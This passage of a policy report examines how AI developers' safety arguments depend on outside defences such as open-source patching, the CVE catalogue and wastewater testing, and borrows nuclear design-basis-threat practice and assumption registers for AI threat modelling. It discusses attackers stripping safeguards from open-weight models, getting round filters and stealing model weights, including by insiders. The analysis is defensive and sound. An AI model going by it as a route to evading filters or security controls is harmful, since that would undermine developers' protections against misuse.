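Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to give defenders a head start by letting them use strong models before the public can. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing by giving Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic explained in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was withholding the model from the public because no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse. In June it invited about 150 more organisations.

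Within a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model.

Anthropic also scanned open-source projects itself, and few of the flaws it reported there have been fixed. Its running count listed 37,966 suspected flaws on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2%. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports and fixed 629 of the reported flaws, about 12%. Anthropic says that human review limits how fast it can report.

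VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, gives a much harsher account in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's detailed ledger, 15 more than in September. The ledger probably understates progress, since Anthropic's headline count of fixes rose from 421 to 629 over about the same period. But Anthropic hasn't reconciled the two counts, and outsiders can't check most of the findings. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained about the data withheld in an earlier count.

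The severity ratings also look too high. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers called 51.3% high or critical, according to Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 reports from a newer Anthropic scanning service weren't vulnerabilities. This doesn't contradict the 94.2%, because that figure covers only findings that outside firms had reviewed, and the newer service leaves more of the checking to maintainers.

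OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access in the company's Daybreak programme. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general models without some of the usual filters, and Daybreak Red gives them models trained for security research. On OpenAI's own set of advanced security requests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%, or 2.0% with Blue access, while the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

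Through Patch the Planet, OpenAI pays security researchers to work with maintainers and prepare repairs. By 25 October, according to Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026), the researchers had 1,995 findings in 68 projects and had written repairs for 679 of them, and maintainers had accepted 466. That is about 23% of the findings, compared with less than 2% of Anthropic's suspected flaws. The two lists start at different stages, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that maintainers get further when a finding arrives with a repair.

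In November OpenAI gave Red customers a newer model, GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI had used it to find 81 new flaws in Firefox and 948 potential ones in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most servers. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) puts the cost of the search at $1.2 million, which would be under $1,300 per potential Linux flaw. An attacker with a similar model could presumably search as cheaply.

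Who gets access is disputed. Max Justicz, a hobbyist who found a severe flaw through Daybreak Blue, told Fernholz that he had joined by uploading a photo of his driver's licence (*OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*). He also thought OpenAI had since made Blue worse at finding flaws. Some security professionals complain that they work under limits while attackers can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

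### The shared catalogue of flaws

Defenders can repair a flaw only if they hear about it. Most rely on the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue, which gives each publicly known flaw a number so that finders, software makers and customers know they are discussing the same one. The non-profit MITRE runs the catalogue, and CISA pays for it.

In April 2025 the contract came within a day of lapsing before CISA extended it. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a plan in Congress to write CISA's responsibility into law through the 2027 defence bill. Press reports in 2025 also said that CISA had lost about 1,000 people, close to a third of its staff.

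Meanwhile, submissions to the catalogue grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026), which also cites a forecast of about 96,000 new entries for 2026. VulnCheck had counted 93,450 by 9 November, so the year will probably end above the forecast.

CISA published a plan in September to improve the quality of the entries. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports that experts were sceptical, partly because the agency had not released the baseline figures needed to judge progress. If an entry is incomplete and doesn't properly identify the affected product, the software that companies use to scan their systems may miss the flaw, and the companies will go on believing that they are up to date.

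### Outbreak detection and medical countermeasures

Health authorities often learn of an outbreak from doctors, after people become ill enough to see one. Testing sewage for traces of a pathogen also detects infections in people who never see a doctor, but a standard test finds only the pathogens it is designed to detect. Laboratories can instead sequence all the genetic material in a sample, which costs more but can reveal an unexpected pathogen, such as an engineered virus.

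Late detection matters because outbreaks grow exponentially. Suppose infections double every four days, starting from one case. There are 32 cases after 20 days and 128 after 28. If a health department loses its sewage testing and notices an outbreak eight days later, it starts its response with four times as many cases. In a simple estimate where harm is proportional to that number, the marginal risk of every model that helps people start outbreaks also rises fourfold. Real outbreaks grow less smoothly, but by the same estimate, a city that begins testing and detects outbreaks eight days sooner cuts that risk to a quarter.

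In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has run a national wastewater testing programme since 2020. The Trump administration's budget request for the 2026 fiscal year would have cut its funding from about $125 million a year to $25 million. Congress sets the budget, so a request is only an early warning. A safety argument should use the amount Congress approved and the number of places that still test.

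Countermeasures are vaccines, drugs and equipment that limit harm once an outbreak has begun. In August 2025 the US health department announced that it was ending 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. It argued that these vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections and that the money would do more good elsewhere, which many scientists dispute. The main advantage of mRNA vaccines against a deliberate release is speed, since developers can redesign them soon after they have a new pathogen's genetic sequence. Ending the projects weakened safety arguments that assumed a quick vaccine against an unfamiliar virus, whether or not the department was right about ordinary flu.

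It is hard to say how much weaker, because, as Bengio and colleagues found, there is little evidence on such defences. A developer therefore can't easily work out from a budget figure how much the risk has changed.

### Whether AI favours defenders

Defenders have one lasting advantage in software. They can scan their code before they release it, and a flaw they remove is gone for attackers too. Anthropic expects this to make important software far safer eventually, and there is good evidence for it where the people who find a flaw also control the code, as at Mozilla. Companies using an Anthropic tool on their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. According to Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026), IBM and Red Hat found and fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used Java libraries and adapted the fixes to the older versions that customers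 still run.

Most of the evidence that software flaws are found faster than they are fixed comes from open-source projects. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* describes a list in which 11 of 23 critical projects had only one or two maintainers. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. According to CIS's *Security Stagflation*, some programmes that pay people to report flaws have also closed because of the backlog.

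Both claims can be true at different times. Suppose a project has 300 hidden flaws, an AI scanner that reports 50 a month, and maintainers who can repair 10 a month. After six months the scanner has found all the flaws, but the maintainers have repaired only 60 and need another 24 months to finish. A faster scanner wouldn't bring that date forward, but maintainers who could repair 20 a month would finish in 15 months instead of 30. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking by perhaps four to seven months, so attackers could start finding the same flaws before most of them are repaired.

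AI can also speed up the repairs, though people still have to check the results. Trail of Bits, the security firm that runs Patch the Planet with OpenAI, reviewed more than 130 of its accepted changes and found that they caused 21 new faults, such as broken features. By the firm's own assessment, none of these faults weakened a security protection.

So far attackers seem to have made little use of the flaws that Anthropic found. VulnCheck traced 442 catalogue entries to the company and found that attackers had used only two. This is somewhat reassuring about flaws that are already public, but we can't infer much from it about the thousands that maintainers haven't yet repaired. On present evidence, defenders have an advantage in software whose makers repair it quickly and update it automatically. That advantage is still only a prediction for volunteer-run projects and for machines that nobody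 updates. PHP 8.1 and older, for example, will get no official repair.

None of this applies easily to biology. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines overnight, whereas a vaccine has to be tested in trials, manufactured and delivered.

### Defences that a developer does not control

An AI developer doesn't run the hospitals, the sewage tests or the CVE catalogue, and nobody has a duty to tell it when one of them weakens. Sometimes people keep a weakness secret on purpose. Between August and October, only the people working on the PHP repair knew that a large part of the web was open to attack, so another developer whose safety argument assumed well-defended websites could not have known that the assumption was wrong. IBM and Red Hat didn't name the Java libraries they had repaired.

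Other news arrives late. Verizon published its figures in May 2026 for a period that began in November 2024, so a developer that waited for them learned of a decline up to a year and a half after it started.

Access programmes can also stop for unrelated reasons. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled customers' access to Claude Fable 5 after the US government applied export controls to it, according to the Atlantic Council. A safety argument that relied on defenders having that model would have stopped holding as soon as they lost access.

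When defences improve, a developer may be able to relax its safeguards. In the ransomware example, the developer accepted a marginal risk of 0.25 successful attacks a year, which allowed a model to double the chance of breaking in from 0.2 to 0.4. If better patching halved the chance without AI to 0.1, the model could triple it and still stay within the limit. If patching got worse and the chance without AI rose to 0.4, the model could raise it only by half.

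A developer that relaxes a safeguard because an outside defence has improved should count only the fixes that people have installed. Anthropic warns that its own count covers fixes that maintainers have released, which users may not have adopted. The developer should also be able to restore the safeguard if the defence weakens again, so this reasoning does not work for open-weight models.

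## How nuclear security revises its assumed attacker

An AI developer may learn late, or never, that attackers have become more capable. Nuclear regulators have dealt with the same problem for much longer. They use a design basis threat, an official description of the attacker that a nuclear facility must be able to stop. A government body writes the description and reviews it periodically, and after a major change every operator must show again that its defences are adequate. The method covers only attackers, not other outside assumptions such as which rival products exist. But the United States has used it since the late 1970s, so there is a long record of how it works.

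### What the description contains

*National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* advises governments on how to write a design basis threat. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published this non-binding guidance in 2021, and it includes a blank form. A government fills in the number of attackers, their funding, weapons, explosives, tools and tactics, and the routes they might take. The form also covers whether the attackers are willing to kill or to die, and whether an insider helps them.

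In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines the threat that commercial nuclear power plants must defend against. The public version, *Purpose and scope* (10 CFR 73.1), describes well-trained attackers, "willing to kill or be killed", who may come in several groups through several entrances. They carry automatic weapons and explosives, and an employee may help them. The regulation also covers vehicle bombs on land and water, and cyberattacks. A secret version gives details such as the number of attackers and the size of the bomb.

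Some of the IAEA's drafting advice would also help people who write threat models for AI. The IAEA advises drafters not to combine the most extreme traits of several groups into one attacker, because the attacker has to be someone who could exist. It also advises them to be careful about leaving out a highly capable group only because it seems to lack a motive. Drafters should record why they left anyone out, and reconsider if new information affects the reason.

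The IAEA also warns drafters against leaving an attacker out of the official threat just because existing security would stop him. An operator might later remove that security because no attacker in the official threat made it necessary. An AI developer could make the same mistake by leaving novices out of its threat model because its filter stops them, then dropping the filter because the threat model doesn't mention novices.

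The government describes the attacker, and each operator works out with the regulator how that attacker might strike its site. The operator then designs its defences against such an attack and submits a security plan for approval. The IAEA recommends this approach mainly where an attack could have severe consequences, because it requires more staff and skill from both the operator and the regulator. For less dangerous material, the regulator can prescribe a set of measures instead.

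The operator has to keep the attackers from destroying or disabling vital equipment, but doesn't have to defeat them in a military sense. In 2003 the NRC's commissioners agreed that a duty to defeat them might require tactics that the law forbids private guards to use.

### Attackers that operators need not stop

Every design basis threat leaves out some attackers. The IAEA advises the state to set a level of attacker capability above which the state, not the operator, has the main responsibility. The state should include attackers above that level in its own contingency plan, and the operator may still help it respond.

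American nuclear plant operators don't have to defend against an "enemy of the United States", whether a foreign government or another person. This rule dates from 1967, before the first design basis threat. Officials at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said it was meant to cover a possible Cuban attack on a plant in Florida, according to *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency.

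After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC did not use this rule to exempt plants from defending against al Qaeda. It said instead that private guards can't reasonably be expected to stop every threat, and that defending against attacks from the air is mainly the federal government's responsibility.

But the commissioners never agreed on what makes an attacker an enemy of the United States. When the NRC proposed adding certain weapons to the assumed threat, the industry replied that only such an enemy would have them. One commissioner took the same view of two weapons that the NRC's own staff wanted to include. Without a definition, the rule could exclude almost any weapon that was expensive to defend against.

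### From intelligence reports to mock attacks

The revision of 2003 followed most of the steps that the IAEA later recommended.

| Step | IAEA guidance, 2021 | NRC's revision of 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence review | Agencies pool and check information on possible attackers | Staff screened reports of what terrorists had done |
| Drafting | Officials describe credible attackers, then adjust for policy factors such as cost | Staff completed a draft by January 2003 |
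| Consultation | Other authorities and affected parties comment | Industry, states and federal agencies commented between January and April |
| Approval | One designated authority decides | Commissioners voted in April 2003 |
| Compliance | Operators design defences and the regulator reviews their plans | New plans by 29 April 2004, defences in place by 29 October 2004 |
| Testing | Regulator evaluates how well each design works | Mock attacks at every site, once every three years |

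To decide which capabilities the assumed attacker should have, the NRC's staff asked who had demonstrated each one and where. The staff gave less weight to a weapon if only groups in a civil war had used it, because terrorists in the United States would find it harder to organise and stay hidden. They also considered how easy the weapon was to buy and whether its past targets had been as well guarded as a nuclear plant.

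The number of attackers fell within the size range of most known terrorist cells. The staff considered a larger number but thought a bigger group would be more likely to be caught before it struck. They also assumed that if several cells acted together, as on 11 September, they wouldn't necessarily attack the same plant. Intelligence officials told GAO they had nothing to contradict this, but stressed how little anyone knew about threats to nuclear plants.

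This method relies heavily on past attacks, but the IAEA's guidance also tells drafters to consider credible capabilities that nobody has yet demonstrated. Considering them matters more for AI, where the most worrying capability may be one attackers gained last month.

The mock attacks test whether a plant can stop the assumed attacker. A trained team tries to reach the equipment whose destruction would release radioactive material, usually three times over three days. After 2001 the NRC began holding these tests every three years instead of every eight, and fitted weapons with lasers to record hits.

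The tests found weaknesses. At one site the attackers destroyed three of their four targets, and the operator agreed to move guards and add locks to slow intruders down. GAO also saw ways a test could make a plant look more secure than it was. Before one exercise, an employee on a safety walk made gestures that might have shown the guards which targets the attackers would choose. The exercises also stopped as soon as the guards won, so a plant with good outer defences might never have its inner ones tested.

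The mock attackers could normally use only the numbers and weapons in the design basis threat, so a plant could pass every test and still be unprepared for a stronger attacker. GAO concluded that a plant's ability to defend itself was essentially limited to attacks that resembled the design basis threat. The NRC later let plants that had clearly won the first two exercises volunteer for a harder third one. An AI company whose testers tried only the methods listed in its threat model could likewise pass every test and still be unprepared for other methods.

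### The American revisions

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 1967 | Rule on enemies of the United States |
| Late 1970s | First design basis threat |
| After 1993 | Vehicle bomb added |
| February 2002 | Interim security orders |
| April 2003 | More attackers, more weapons, larger vehicle bomb |
| March 2007 | General rule replaces the 2003 orders as the basis, and names cyber attack |
| March 2009 | Wider security rule, with procedures for aircraft threats |

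The NRC added the vehicle bomb after the World Trade Center was bombed and someone drove a vehicle into a nuclear site, both in 1993. The 2003 revision followed the attacks of 2001. In both cases the NRC strengthened its assumed attacker only after real attackers had shown what they could do, although its staff were reporting on the threat twice a year.

The NRC revised the assumed threat in 2003, almost 20 months after the September 11 attacks, and plants then had another 18 months to comply. By November 2005, the NRC had run its new mock attacks at 20 of the 65 sites, and it expected to reach the rest by 2007. The commissioners also wanted a period of "regulatory stability" so that plants could adjust. The industry estimated that all security improvements between September 2001 and June 2004 cost over $1.2 billion, or about $18 million per site.

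The 2003 threat consisted of orders to existing plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2005) proposed turning those orders into a general regulation. Congress had meanwhile told the agency to consider 12 factors, including attacks by people with detailed knowledge of a plant (Congressional Research Service, 2008). The proposal assumed attackers might use several teams at several entrances, a wider range of vehicles, and a vehicle bomb combined with another assault (Congressional Research Service, 2006). The final regulation, *Design Basis Threat* (2007), appeared in the Federal Register on 19 March 2007, more than five years after the attacks of 2001.

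The Nuclear Regulatory Commission added cyber attack to its assumed threat in stages. According to a later agency guide, a February 2002 order identified weaknesses in computer networks, including access by modem, and an April 2003 order required plants to address further kinds of cyber attack. The 2007 rule named cyber attack openly, and the agency's chairman supported including it "as an explicit element" of the threat (Klein, in *Chairman Klein's Comments on SECY-06-0219*). Detailed guidance for plants changed more slowly, and Utility Dive reported that the agency took 13 years to update one cyber guide.

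The 2007 rule covered attacks from land, water and the internet but not from the air, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations*. When NRC staff drafted the 2003 threat, they left out attackers who enter a plant by air because terrorists had rarely entered fixed sites that way. The 2009 rule required reactor operators to prepare procedures for specific aircraft threats, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014). Plants must therefore prepare for an air attack, but they don't have to be able to stop one.

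Drones make this division harder to defend because they are cheap and an attacker can operate them from a distance. The IAEA's 2021 guidance names drones among the threats that states should consider. As of July 2026, the public American text still didn't mention them. The secret version may cover drones, so the omission doesn't prove that plants are unprepared.

The Department of Energy, which guards the country's nuclear weapons, defines the attacker its own sites must prepare for. In 2004, it issued a list of terrorist capabilities in February, a task force finished re-examining the threat in September, and the department revised its assumed attacker in October. The new version included weapons that the NRC left out, even for sites where the danger was a release of radiation, as at a power plant. The department assumed a stronger attacker for sites that hold nuclear weapons because it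 thought the consequences of theft or detonation would be "orders of magnitude" worse.

### Whether cost shaped the threat

The industry's trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute, objected to several parts of the January 2003 draft. It said defending against one weapon would cost each site $1 million to $7 million at first and up to $2 million a year afterwards. For all 65 sites, that is $65 million to $455 million, plus up to $130 million a year. It also said some sites didn't have enough land to keep a large vehicle bomb at a safe distance.

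The NRC's staff then reduced the bomb to the size the industry had proposed and removed several of the weapons the industry had objected to. They kept a violent insider and one disputed weapon, which terrorists had used widely since the 1970s. The commissioners later removed that weapon and one other, reduced the weight each attacker could carry, and let plants use background checks and other staff monitoring to lower the likelihood of a violent insider.

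GAO considered the procedure generally logical and well defined, but it objected that the same staff had assessed the intelligence and heard the industry's complaints at the same time. According to GAO, they made changes the industry wanted although the intelligence had not changed. This made it look as though the assumed threat depended on what plants could afford to stop. GAO also found that the commissioners had no explicit criteria for what private guards could reasonably be expected to do, and that they gave different reasons for their votes.

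The NRC replied that the changes came from further analysis of the intelligence and of what defences were reasonable. It had combined the two tasks to save time after 2001, and had since gone back to drafting a proposal before consulting the industry. It denied that it had been arbitrary, said that the commissioners' voting records explained their decisions, and argued that detailed criteria could restrict their judgement too much.

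GAO did not show that cost decided any particular change. It found that the changes came after the industry's objections and often matched them, but this would also have happened if some objections were right. The objection to the vehicle bomb, for example, had some basis, because bombs as large as the one in the draft were rare. The evidence that cost was the reason is stronger for the two weapons the commissioners removed, because their own staff had made a good intelligence case for including them. One commissioner accepted that attackers were increasingly likely to use these weapons but asked whether it was reasonable to expect private guards to stop them.

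GAO had said only that the process raised the possibility of inappropriate influence by the industry. The watchdog group POGO went further in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, where Brian said that GAO's report detailed "inappropriate influence."

According to a follow-up note from GAO, the agency's threat staff now give senior management an initial assessment before the agency asks for outside comments on it, and a different branch evaluates those comments first.

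Cost is a legitimate factor in deciding which attackers an operator must stop, because a society can't pay to defend every site against every attacker. The IAEA allows officials to consider cost, but only after they have described the credible attackers. If officials record both the credible attackers and those the operator must stop, anyone with access can compare the two and ask who will deal with the rest. When cost influences the description of credible attackers, the rest are left out of the record and nobody plans for them.

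An AI developer is more exposed to this problem than the NRC was, because its own staff assess the attackers, its managers know what each safeguard costs, and its executives approve the result. A developer could at least have different people assess the attackers and the cost of safeguards, and keep both descriptions on file.

### Attackers in AI security

The closest equivalent in AI is the scale from OC1 to OC5, which RAND published in 2024 for protecting model weights and the SaferAI team used in its estimates of cyber risk. From lowest to highest, its categories are amateurs, professionals looking for easy targets, criminal syndicates and insiders, ordinary operations by leading state-level hacking institutions, and top-priority state operations. RAND pairs each category with a security level, so SL4 means protection that would probably stop most attacks in the fourth category.

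RAND's scale describes what each kind of attacker can do, but somebody still has to decide which attacker a company must be able to stop. Anthropic's July 2026 policy makes the answer depend on conditions outside the company. Security for the most capable models should match the abilities of the "strongest plausible threat actors", not counting any that have accepted credible industry-wide safety rules. Anthropic estimates that this would mean roughly SL4.

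| | NRC | RAND | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the description | A regulator | A research organisation | A developer |
| How it describes the attacker | Weapons, tactics, insiders, with numbers kept secret | Five levels of skill and resources | The strongest plausible attacker outside a credible regime |
| What changes the requirement | A review, a vote and a deadline | Nothing, because it sets no requirement | Any change in who the strongest attacker is |
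| Who must comply | Every licensed plant | Nobody | Nobody, since it is a recommendation for the industry |

Anthropic's rule can't go out of date the way a fixed number of attackers can. If a criminal group acquired the skills of a state agency, the requirement would rise without anyone rewriting the policy. A treaty could also lower it, because developers and states that joined a credible safety regime would no longer have to treat one another as threats to their weights. The rule's weakness is that honest experts can disagree about which attackers are plausible, and no authority settles the question, whereas a nuclear plant's managers know exactly how many attackers they have to prepare for.

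Anthropic also presents the rule as a recommendation for the whole industry and says it can't commit to following it unilaterally.

An earlier version of the policy shows how a developer can narrow the threat it plans for. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders working for a state, from the attackers that its security standard for models at its biological weapons threshold had to stop. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic gave two main reasons. It was concerned about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which it thought was more likely to result from a way around the filters than from theft. It also said that only a few employees could carry out a theft.

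The argument assumes that a thief would keep the model. If an employee published the stolen weights instead, many people could use a copy without safeguards. Anthropic may have considered this and thought it unlikely, but it doesn't mention the possibility in its published explanation. Anthropic also made the change in the same month it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. There is no evidence that cost played a part but, as with the NRC in 2003, the timing makes it hard for an outsider to rule that out.

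For models that could automate AI research, the 2026 policy again includes insiders among the assumed attackers. It recommends that developers guard against malicious employees with the highest levels of access, including the chief executive. The Department of Energy similarly assumes a stronger attacker where the consequences would be worse.

### Where the comparison with nuclear plants fails

In nuclear security, a government that doesn't own the plants can define the attackers they must defend against and enforce this through their licences. AI developers mostly decide for themselves which attackers to plan for. Anthropic's policy says third parties should decide which developers need to make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough, but each developer could still choose which attackers to assume. A system closer to the nuclear one would have a government specify the attackers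 that every developer of highly capable models must keep away from its weights, and test the developers' defences with mock intrusions.

A government defining such a threat would also have to say who deals with the attackers it leaves out. The American nuclear rules name the federal government. Anthropic says security against the strongest states would have to reach unprecedented levels, and it plans research on how to do that. But its policy doesn't say who would protect its weights from those states in the meantime.

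Governments usually know more than companies about foreign spies, which is a good reason for governments to write the threat description for stolen model weights. Developers can see how criminals use their models, so they know some things about misuse by customers that governments don't. A useful threat description would need information from both. In its guidance, the IAEA already asks nuclear operators to pass on what they hear and regulators to share urgent warnings without waiting for a full review.

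Nuclear security revises its assumed attacker slowly by the standards of AI. The IAEA suggests reviewing the threat every 12 to 18 months, and the deadline for new defences under the American revision of 2003 came just over three years after the attacks of 2001. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only months, so a hacking skill that only closed models had when drafting began would probably be available in a freely downloadable model well before an 18-month deadline passed.

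One part of the nuclear system is fast enough. The IAEA suggests agreeing in advance on several levels of heightened threat, each with extra measures that operators must introduce when the authorities declare that level. An AI developer could likewise prepare and test a stricter filter in advance, and turn it on the same day it learns of a new danger. This would give the developer time to review the safety argument properly.

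A nuclear plant has a fence, and its guards need to stop only the people who try to cross it. Roughly the same is true of the servers that hold a model's weights, so a design basis threat fits weight theft fairly well. It fits misuse less well, because the attacker is one customer among millions and the developer has to let the others in. A threat description for misuse would have to specify how skilled the attacker is, how much time and money they will spend on getting round the filters, and how many accounts they can open.

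A developer can usefully revise its assumed attacker for an open-weight model only before release. OpenAI in effect wrote a design basis threat for gpt-oss when it chose which attacker's changes to the model to imitate and test. That test would no longer cover attackers who later became richer or more skilled, or who had access to cheaper computing. The IAEA suggests that states consider designing new nuclear plants against a stronger attacker than their current assessment describes, because improvements are expensive once a plant is running. A developer cannot improve weights it has already published, so it should test against the strongest attacker it expects during the years people will use the model.

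## Keeping a register of assumptions and scanning for change

Nuclear regulators write down their assumptions about attackers and review them on a schedule. The safety argument for an AI model depends on many more outside facts, and developers have written down few of them. Anthropic's February Risk Report listed some things to watch but set no figures for them. Ziosi and colleagues left monitoring and review out of their survey of open problems to keep its scope manageable. The most developed methods for recording assumptions and watching for change come from military planning, government statistics and car safety.

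### Finding the assumptions in an argument

The basic method is to ask, for each step of the argument, what must be true outside the model for that step to hold. Suppose a developer writes that firms that make DNA to order would notice a dangerous request. For this to be true, the attacker must order the DNA instead of printing it, the firm must screen its orders, its database must cover the sequence, and someone must investigate the match before the firm ships anything. Any one of these four assumptions can fail while the other three hold.

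RAND developed a fuller method for the US Army around 1990. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, define an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies an organisation's plans. They found that organisations rarely write their assumptions down, and they recommend inferring them from the choices in a plan. For example, an army that prefers attack to defence must believe something about the world that makes attack the better choice. Similarly, Anthropic was concerned about long-lasting ways round its filters because it believed a non-expert would need weeks of help.

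The RAND team tried this on the Army's draft fighting doctrine of September 1990 and agreed with its writers on 23 underlying assumptions, 15 stated in the draft and 8 implicit. The team counted an assumption as important if the plan would have to change significantly were it false. For example, the Army expected to fight alongside other countries, but its operations would be much the same if it fought alone, so that assumption was not important. The implicit assumption that American long-range weapons would work was important, because the doctrine depended on them.

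The team published nine of the 23 assumptions as examples and, in hindsight, thought only the implicit ones among the nine were arguably important. This evidence comes from one document, and the people who found the implicit assumptions also judged their importance. Still, a developer that only copies the stated assumptions out of its safety case may well miss the ones that matter most.

### Warning signs, protection and hedges

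The planners then ask which important assumptions could fail within the period the plan covers. Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, calls these "load-bearing, vulnerable assumptions". For a closed model, the period might run to the next scheduled review. For an open-weight model, it lasts as long as people use copies of the model.

To work out what could change over 30 years, the RAND team asked a group of analysts and Army officers to imagine they had been asleep for that long. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before saying what the Army should be for. Sixteen people started and 14 finished all three rounds. Their questions showed which changes they thought were both possible and important, and nobody had to predict the future. A developer could run a shorter version by asking its experts to imagine 18 months without news, then list the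 ten things they would want to know before confirming that a model was still safe.

For each vulnerable assumption, the planners choose a signpost, an event or threshold that shows the assumption is becoming weaker or stronger. A good signpost is unambiguous and hard to fake. The RAND team imagined a future in which the United Nations had replaced the United States as the world's policeman, but they could find no single event that would clearly show this had happened. A UN peacekeeping mission would be some evidence, as would many other events.

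Planners can also act before an assumption fails. A shaping action is meant to keep the assumption true, or to make it false if that would be welcome. A hedging action prepares the organisation for the failure. A developer that relies on DNA screening could lobby for a law that makes screening compulsory (shaping) and test a stricter biology filter that it doesn't yet need (hedging).

Dewar and colleagues' main commercial example is the oil company Shell, which was considering a multibillion-dollar gas platform in the North Atlantic. The plan assumed that gas prices would stay high. Shell's planners saw that prices could collapse if the Soviet Union opened up and European governments dropped their informal 35% limit on Soviet supplies, so they watched for a reforming Soviet leader and already had Mikhail Gorbachev on their list. Shell hedged by cutting the platform's cost and not buying other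 oil companies at high prices. When oil prices fell, it bought reserves at half their price six months earlier. The story comes from Peter Schwartz, who had led Shell's scenario planning, and people tend to publish the scenarios that came true.

Nobody has the resources for every hedge, so the RAND team suggest a test for which ones to start now. A hedge can wait if a warning will come early enough to complete it. If no warning will come, it can wait only if the organisation could carry it out quickly after the assumption fails. Because Verizon's repair figures arrive so late, a developer that needs three months to build a stricter filter should build it now, but can wait to switch it on.

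There is little evidence that assumption-based planning works. Dewar and colleagues say that nothing done in the short term can prove the worth of a planning method, and they judge theirs by whether planners find it useful. That is a low standard, though it is hard to think of a better practical test. Parts of the Army did find the method useful.

### What a register contains

Eight fields cover what a reader of an assumption register would have to know to check one of its entries.

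| Field | What it contains | Closest existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The assumption, in words that could turn out false | British government logs |
| Claim it supports | The step of the argument that fails with it | Car safety indicators |
| Evidence and date | Why people believed it, and when | British government logs |
| Warning sign | Something observable that would change first | RAND's signposts |
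| Threshold | The value at which the claim no longer holds | Car safety indicators |
| Owner | The person who watches the sign | British government logs, in part |
| Next check | A date | British government logs |
| Response | What the owner does if the threshold is crossed | RAND's hedging actions |

British officials have kept logs of assumptions for years. *The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025), the government's guide to sound analysis, recommends that a log describe each assumption, estimate its effect and reliability, and record who made it, when, why, and who signed it off. It also suggests giving data a "sunset date", after which somebody should refresh or review them. Under the guide, analysts should document whether their work has a limited life or depends on particular conditions. Someone other than the analyst must check the work, a rule that AI developers could easily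 adopt.

The draft template in Best Practice and Impact's *Assumptions and decision log guide* adds ratings for how good the evidence is and how much the result depends on the assumption. It also has a field for other assumptions that this one depends on, which matters for AI because outside changes tend to happen together. For example, if open-weight models catch up in hacking, criminals can build better tools from them, and more people may start attacking. A developer that has linked its assumptions about these three things knows to check all of them when one changes.

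The template contains a date for the next review but no warning sign or threshold, so an assumption that fails a week after one review can go unnoticed until the next. Safety engineers who work on self-driving cars have a better method. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, requires safety performance indicators. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an indicator as a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. Once the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false. A measurement without a threshold or a claim may be useful, but it isn't a safety indicator. The paper's example is how smoothly a car takes corners, which matters to passengers but may have nothing to do with crashes.

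By that definition, the best open-weight model's score on a hacking test is an indicator if the developer has decided which score would make a claim in its safety argument false. The number of open-weight models released each month doesn't meet the definition.

UL 4600 distinguishes leading indicators, which change before any harm occurs, from lagging ones, such as collisions, which count the harm. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) notes that the standard does not accept lagging indicators alone. The standard recommends comparing the two so that engineers can correct leading indicators that predict badly. This comparison is possible for cars, which have many minor accidents, and to some extent for ransomware. Biological attacks are so rare that a leading indicator could be useless for decades before anyone found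 out.

Carmakers also have the advantage of collecting the data from their own vehicles, whereas for most of its outside assumptions an AI developer has to rely on figures that others choose to publish.

### Five rows filled in

The register below is for an invented developer that runs a closed model with strong hacking and biology skills. The evidence is real, but the thresholds and owners are illustrative.

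| Row | Statement | Claim it supports | Evidence and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | No open-weight model matches ours at hacking | Our filter withholds help that attackers can't download | Epoch AI, October 2026: a lag of 6 to 7 months |
| Laboratory services | A novice can't cheaply hire robots for work he can't do | Written help alone rarely leads to a weapon | Early 2026: reported contracts from over $250,000 a year at Emerald |
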